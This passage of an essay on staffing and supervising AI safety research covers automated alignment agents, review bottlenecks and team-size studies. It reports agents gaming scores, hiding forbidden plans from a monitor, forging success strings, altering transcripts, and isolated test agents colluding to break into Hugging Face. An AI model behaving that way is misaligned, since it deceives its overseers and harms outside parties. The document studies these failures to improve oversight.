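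There is fairly good evidence that the team failed for lack of authority and resources. The leads chose the research, but other people decided each quarter whether they could run it. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and Quartz did not independently confirm their account, but Leike had complained about computing power under his own name. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

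There is much less evidence about whether the research plan would have worked, because the team ended after only about a fifth of its planned four years. Its weak-supervision results were mixed but promising enough to continue. The plan might well have failed even with all the promised computing power, since nobody knew how to build a trustworthy automated researcher. At ARIA, by contrast, the people running the programme changed their minds about the research while they still controlled the money.

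An independent FRO would have protected the Superalignment team's budget. Convergent tries to secure as much of an FRO's money as possible at the start, so that the team doesn't have to raise more halfway through. But an outside organization would probably not have had the same access to GPT-4, which the experiments needed. A team inside a company could ask for a written agreement on how many processor-hours it gets per quarter and who can release them. The company could still break the agreement, but the team would know within three months.

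## AI agents doing the engineers' work

OpenAI's Superalignment team closed before it could build its automated alignment researcher. Two former members, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, have since helped test a more modest version of the idea at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Wen, Qiu and others wrote with them, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. The paper says that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

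If agents can do the engineers' work, a lead no longer has to hire someone for each extra experiment. But the lead still has to choose the experiments and find out whether the results are right.

### Ten faults and a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten common faults of language models to correct, one at a time. The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

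| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief when it is false |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguised wording |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
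| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, the work went as follows:

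1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor rejected code that did not match the paper.
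4. The approved code trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it. The agents then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

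It then took the geometric mean of the shares, multiplying them together and taking the root (the cube root for three benchmarks). Suppose a model starts at 60% on each of three benchmarks. A method that raises all three to 80% closes half of each gap and scores 50%. A method that raises them to 100%, 96% and 60% closes 100%, 90% and 0% of the gaps. Those shares average 63%, but their geometric mean is zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving only two of the three benchmarks. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

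The agents made steady progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the faults in nearly all tests with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool.

A score like this suits agents because they can find out within about an hour, without asking anyone, whether an idea worked. A bad idea takes half an hour of training and goes to the bottom of the leaderboard. The five agents produced about 150 scored methods per fault, and the leads didn't have to read a report on each one to find the best.

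Agents also cannot rely on unwritten shared context, because each attempt starts in a fresh session with only a file of notes. The shared forum and the literature survey partly replaced that context. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from the work on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these was a single run, so the differences could be partly chance.

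The people running the study had done much of the lead's job in advance by choosing the faults, checking the benchmarks and writing the rules. This mattered because agents that worked towards only one benchmark found methods that did not carry over to others.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

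The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, excluding the graphics processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

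Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers had only one try. If an idea made the model worse at maths, the researcher who proposed it never found out and could not try a gentler version, whereas an agent could find out and try one within the hour.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-looking method would appear about 8 points better than it is. With four human ideas per fault, the best would appear only about 3 points better. Noise of that size could not explain the 65-point difference on deception, but the agents' extra tries could. The human participants may also have been weaker or less motivated than the best researchers at the large companies.

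In another test, agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion applies to choosing a training method for well-studied problems once someone has defined the score, and every run could draw on a survey of published work. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier research.

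The claims are more cautious than in the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current version drops "reliably" from the title and no longer describes the benchmarks as objective.

In an early follow-up, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent had been working towards that audit, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit does not cover.

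### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it nothing to maximize. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model can handle reliably. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

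Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

| | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
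| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Both graders thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the graders' own, but the agents went wrong in testing them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model on small datasets, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

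The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiments. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic. The median collaborator gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

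Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Since Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. When a task has a score, an agent that gives up on a good idea too early loses little, because it or another agent can come back to it. When there is no score, somebody has to notice the mistake. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working without a lead, so their result does not show that a lead and an agent together would fail. A lead who checked the first agent's work after five hours might have sent it back to its other hypotheses, and this would have taken perhaps half an hour.

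### How much supervision agents need

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour by mid-August. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

An intervention could be a one-line answer or a correction that kept the whole task from failing, and the figure does not distinguish between them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

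Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though humans still supervise this work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate who led what, so it is weaker evidence than an outside count would be. The figure is not specific to safety research.

The hypothetical lead with 20 hours a week for supervision shows why interventions and checks matter. Suppose each agent task would take an engineer 6 hours. The lead spends 15 minutes explaining each task, and half the tasks need a 10-minute intervention, an average of 5 minutes per task. Checking the result takes 40 minutes, or 10 if an acceptance test covers most of the checking.

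| | Lead's time per task | Tasks in 20 hours | Equivalent number of full-time engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead checks the result | 60 minutes | 20 | 3 |
| Acceptance test does most of the checking | 30 minutes | 40 | 6 |

The same lead could direct five human engineers at 4 hours each. In the first row, replacing them with agents would be much cheaper but would get less work done. Engineers need less of the lead's time per task because they remember last week's decisions and check some of their own work. Agents get more done than the engineers only in the second row. In the Anthropic study, the lead's time per attempt was close to zero once the scoring program was ready.

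### When output doubles

Inside Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share left unchanged + share sped up / speed-up of that share)

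If engineering takes 60% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. The formula assumes that checking takes no longer than before, but faster engineering usually produces more to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI, whose effect they cautiously estimate at 1.46 times.

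The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because it also had more developers at work. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to every 100 pull requests at the start, those percentages give:

| | Before | April 2026 |
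|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Pull requests that nobody reviewed became nine times as common. Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one commented on only slightly more. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

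He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo, or in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is somewhat reassuring for a software company, where customers complain when a feature breaks, but a research team may get no such warning about a faulty scoring script.

In a hypothetical research team, five engineers each produce four changes a week, and the lead spends 30 minutes reviewing each one. One change in ten contains a serious error, and the lead catches 70% of these errors in the changes they review. The team's output then doubles from 20 to 40 changes a week.

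| | Changes a week | Lead's review time | Serious errors made | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 hours | 2 | 0.6 |
| After, lead reviews everything | 40 | 20 hours | 4 | 1.2 |
| After, lead still spends 10 hours | 40 | 10 hours | 4 | 2.6 |
| After, 10 hours plus an AI reviewer that catches half the errors | 40 | 10 hours | 4 | 1.3 |

In the second row, reviewing takes all of the lead's supervision time. In the third, the lead reviews only half the changes, and the team misses more than four times as many errors as before. The AI reviewer helps a lot, but only if the lead still catches 70% of the errors it misses. If those errors are also the hardest for people to notice, the last figure is too low.

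Reviews may also take longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review time grew in proportion, reviewing all 40 changes would take about 35 hours a week.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

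Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes records of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reads perhaps 20,000 tokens an hour. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, reading one would take 150 hours, and reading them all would take almost 100 working years.

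The three investigators handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short passages for the investigators to read. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of credits on the agents, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day of work. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

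The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which also needed checking. It was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered most. Wijk and colleagues checked samples, but short passages made little sense without the surrounding messages, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust. They found errors they had overlooked for some time and expect that others remain. They also noticed that the analysing agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the account too charitable.

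Another problem with using GPT-5.6 Sol was that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model, so the investigators could not rule out that it would mislead them. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Random samples were more useful for narrower questions. To check whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

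Checking a sample of the agents' claims measures how reliable their analysis is but doesn't correct errors outside the sample. Suppose the agents' reports make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. Checking 50 claims at random gives the investigators a 92% chance of finding at least one error, but on average they would find only two or three, leaving about 47 in the reports.

Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

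### Checking the acceptance test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their work would be scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for another way to pass. They worked out how to generate the secret string that was supposed to prove success. They believed a program would also read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such alterations, though all those the investigators found were small tests.

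An acceptance test saves a lead's time only if work that passes it is good. An engineer who notices a loophole can usually see that using it would defeat the test's purpose, and will often report it. Agents may use the loophole instead, and hundreds of them working in parallel are more likely to find one. METR had the same difficulty when deciding how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, with some attempts falling into more than one category:

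- In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it made training data that imitated a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor.

Only one cheating attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, so if the monitor missed half, the true share was nearly 5%. The monitor that confirmed each case was also running Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

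If a method scored well only because one of its repeated runs was lucky, the team can easily find out by scoring the leading methods again on fresh data. Checking is harder when the test leaves something out. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could fail even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment work has no clear measure of success and is hard to supervise, so it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it was not. Running more agents would not necessarily help, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic also reports that teams of agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those found by single agents.

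Leads can reduce these risks by keeping the scoring program where agents cannot reach it, holding back one benchmark, and confirming that every task has a legitimate solution. They can also plant faults to estimate how many real ones a reviewer misses, much as LIGO tested its analysts with a false signal. Suppose a lead plants 20 faults in some code, and an AI reviewer finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with 35 real faults. The code probably had about 50 real faults, so about 15 remain. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and creating such faults takes someone who knows the research well.

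## What studies of team size in science show

A lead who can add engineers or AI agents to a project has to decide whether a bigger team would do better research. Several studies have used citations to compare small and large teams across science. The best known found that small teams are more likely to start new directions and large teams to build on existing ones. Other researchers have since disputed both its measure and its result.

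### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). These were 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*.

The study scored each work with the disruption index. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it was based on, and as developmental if they cite both.

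disruption index = (works citing only the paper − works citing the paper and its references) / all later works citing either

Suppose 30 later works cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 60 cite only the references. The index is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. It ranges from −1 (purely developmental) to 1 (purely disruptive).

### The size of the effect

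In the team's 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but the solo papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten wrote highly cited papers more often, but those papers were rarely among the most disruptive.

The difference looks much smaller in the raw scores. Each additional author lowered the index by an average of 0.00027. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others in a ranking.

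Large teams may also take on different questions from small ones. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and found a drop of 0.00018 per additional author, about two thirds of the original effect. Controlling for topic as well made little further difference. But these comparisons could still miss differences between questions that affect team size. A physicist might write a speculative paper with one colleague and then work on the same broad topic with fifty people because the project requires building a detector.

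The main exceptions to the pattern were fields such as engineering and computing. Researchers in these fields publish mostly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. The software results may not be a better guide to AI research, because the network used to calculate the index included only 26,900 projects, and 69% of them had the maximum score of 1.

### Long reference lists and missing ones

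The index also depends on how many works a paper cites. Suppose the invented paper had cited a few more well-known works, and later researchers had reacted to it in exactly the same way:

| Later works | Original reference list | Longer reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the paper | 30 | 25 |
| Cite the paper and a reference | 10 | 15 |
| Cite only references | 60 | 160 |
| Disruption index | 0.20 | 0.05 |

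Reference lists have grown over time, and larger teams tend to write longer ones. Papers in *Nature* averaged 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) analysed 7.8 million papers and found that the disruption index rose slightly with team size after controlling for the number of references and citations. Papers with 25 authors differed from those with two by only 0.09 standard deviations.

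Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis had counted only citations from the first five years. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year limit, but it turned negative when they counted twenty years of citations to the same papers. They think small teams' work often takes a decade or more to be recognized.

Missing references in the database can also inflate disruption scores. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. They looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references. They were disputing a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive, which *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*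 (2025) defends. Missing references probably don't explain the team-size result, because it also appears among papers with at least five recorded references.

### Two opposite results in October 2026

Huang and Xie (2026), critics of the original study, report that check in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They first reproduced the small-team advantage in 47 million publications. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether the researchers counted citations over two years or thirty. The short time limit therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

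Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on six collections of recognized breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers. The new index ranked a random breakthrough above a random ordinary paper 94–98% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 26–79% for the original index.

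Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They use the example of a Nobel Prize-winning paper on a state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate. The prize-winning paper reported a condensate made from sodium that was much larger than the one another group had already made from rubidium.

| Compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| The rubidium paper | −0.59 |
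| A parallel study of lithium | −0.04 |
| An earlier magnetic trap | +0.89 |
| An earlier optical trap | +0.96 |
| Average over all references (new index) | +0.61 |
| Original index | −0.55 |

The new index makes the paper look disruptive because it gives obscure references the same weight as famous ones. If 1,000 later works cite a paper, but only 100 works have ever cited one of its references, then at most 100 works can cite both. The score against that reference is therefore at least (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8, however closely the paper followed it.

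This is a convincing criticism of the new index. The test on prizes doesn't resolve it, because committees also reward important work that develops an earlier discovery. But the original index may still be biased. Lin and colleagues find no consistent relationship between the original index and the length of the reference list, while Huang and Xie find that the index falls steeply as the list grows to about 30 references. Differences between their samples may partly explain this.

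Among papers with equally long reference lists, Lin and colleagues found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. This supports half of the 2019 claim, but it doesn't show that small teams are more disruptive. Lingfei Wu co-wrote the 2019 study and both replies, so one group produced much of the defence. For now, the effect of team size on disruption seems too small and uncertain to help a lead decide how many people to put on a project.

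### Flat and hierarchical teams

Teams of the same size can work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) estimated how many members of each team had led the research. They began with 89,575 contribution statements from four journals. Authors counted as leaders if they had done at least one of seven tasks, such as conceiving, designing, supervising or writing up the work, and as support if they had collected data, performed experiments or analysed results.

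The lead ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors. A team of ten with three leaders has a ratio of 0.3. In a completely flat team, everyone leads and the ratio is 1.

Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to infer who had led and applied it to 16.4 million papers. The model used information such as an author's career age, past publications and contribution to the paper's references. The predicted and reported ratios had a correlation of 0.66, so the predictions accounted for only about 44% of the variation (0.66²).

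Flatter teams combined topics in more unusual ways than hierarchical teams and did less work that developed existing ideas, even after the researchers controlled for team size. Papers from flatter teams had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporting authors published less.

The finding about unusual combinations does not depend on the disruption index, so criticisms of that index do not apply to it. But Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. Leads may be more likely to share decisions when their question is open-ended than when their plan is settled. If so, giving more people a say in a project with a settled plan might not make it more original.

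The categories also fit AI research imperfectly. If a statement said that Callum McDougall "developed" a tool and "analysed" outputs for the DiffusionGemma study, he would be placed in the supporting group, although his discoveries helped determine what the team learned.

### Small teams in AI safety

No published study seems to have measured this pattern in AI safety. The disruption index would be hard to use there, because most empirical safety papers are less than ten years old and many appear only on company websites or forums. Individual results can at least show what small teams have achieved.

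One is a 2023 study of grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly improves on examples it hasn't seen. Neel Nanda and four co-authors trained a small model on clock-style addition, where 9 + 5 can equal 2. They worked out the method the model had learned and used that knowledge to define measures of its progress, which showed the method developing gradually before the sudden improvement.

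In 2022 work on latent knowledge, Collin Burns and three co-authors looked for a model's internal representation of truth without using labelled answers. They searched its activations for a direction that assigned consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, so that if one was probably true, the other was probably false.

The third is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and seven co-authors reported in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave people.

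| Work | Authors |
|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 4 |
| Grokking | 5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 8 |
| Gemma Scope | 10 |
| Redwood's injury classifier | 12 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 26 |
| METR's first time-horizon paper | 26 |
| *Circuit Tracing* | 27 |

Eight authors would be a fairly large team in the studies that cover all of science. But author counts can overstate how many people did the exploratory work. Redwood's critics described the grokking study as mainly the work of two independent researchers, and the latent knowledge study as the work of two PhD students.

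Author counts can also understate the labour involved. METR's paper lists 26 authors but not all the contractors who timed its tasks, and the emergent-misalignment study depended on a model that OpenAI had built.

Some of the large projects also began with exploration by very few people. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton, for example, did much of the early testing of Anthropic's sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues report a similar sequence in science generally, in which large teams build on successful research by small teams.

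These examples are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often small teams succeed. Redwood's critics acknowledged that they had picked their examples from the best academic and independent work. Suppose 800 people work in 200 teams of four, and another 800 in 20 teams of 40. If every team has a 5% chance of a famous result, the small teams will produce ten on average and the large teams one. If each large team had a 20% chance, they would still produce only four on average.

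Comparing papers cannot establish how best to divide a fixed number of people into teams. Even if Huang and Xie are right that the average ten-author paper is more disruptive than the average two-author paper, five pairs might together achieve more than one team of ten.

### Why exploratory work is hard to divide

In exploratory research, the next experiment often depends on a surprise in the last one. Tom Lieberum, who worked on the grokking study, noticed an unexpected repeating pattern inside the model, which Nanda then had to explain. When a model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers, Betley and his colleagues had to find out whether the code itself was the cause. They trained a model on the same code, but changed the training data so that users asked for it for a security class, and the harmful answers largely disappeared. They would have had little reason to plan this test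 before seeing the harmful answers.

When several people share exploratory work, each has to learn what the others found before choosing the next step. Suppose a project has ten experiments, each with 12 hours of work that the team can split evenly. Each pair of members also spends 2 hours exchanging context, either once at the start if the project is planned or for every experiment if it is exploratory.

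| People | Time for the planned project | Time for the exploratory project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| 2 | 62 hours | 80 hours |
| 3 | 44 hours | 80 hours |
| 4 | 36 hours | 90 hours |
| 6 | 30 hours | 120 hours |

Six people finish the planned project in a quarter of the time one person needs. On the exploratory project they are no faster than one person, and they use 720 hours of labour instead of 120.

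The result depends on how people exchange context. If one two-hour meeting after each experiment gives everyone the context they need, six people can finish the exploratory project in 40 hours. In Redwood's indirect-object study, the team might have been able to share in a meeting the surprising finding that other parts of the model compensated for the ones it removed. Its judgment about which explanation to test next would have been harder to share.

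Small teams may have seemed more disruptive in the 2019 study for reasons other than having less to explain to each other. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams take fewer risks because they need a steady stream of successes to keep their funding. They found that small teams with government grants were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. If small teams were more disruptive only because they had less to explain, a grant should not have removed their advantage. However, reviewers may have chosen small teams with safe proposals, or the teams may have felt bound to the experiments they had proposed, which would make it hard to pursue a surprising result even if members needed no time to explain it to each other.
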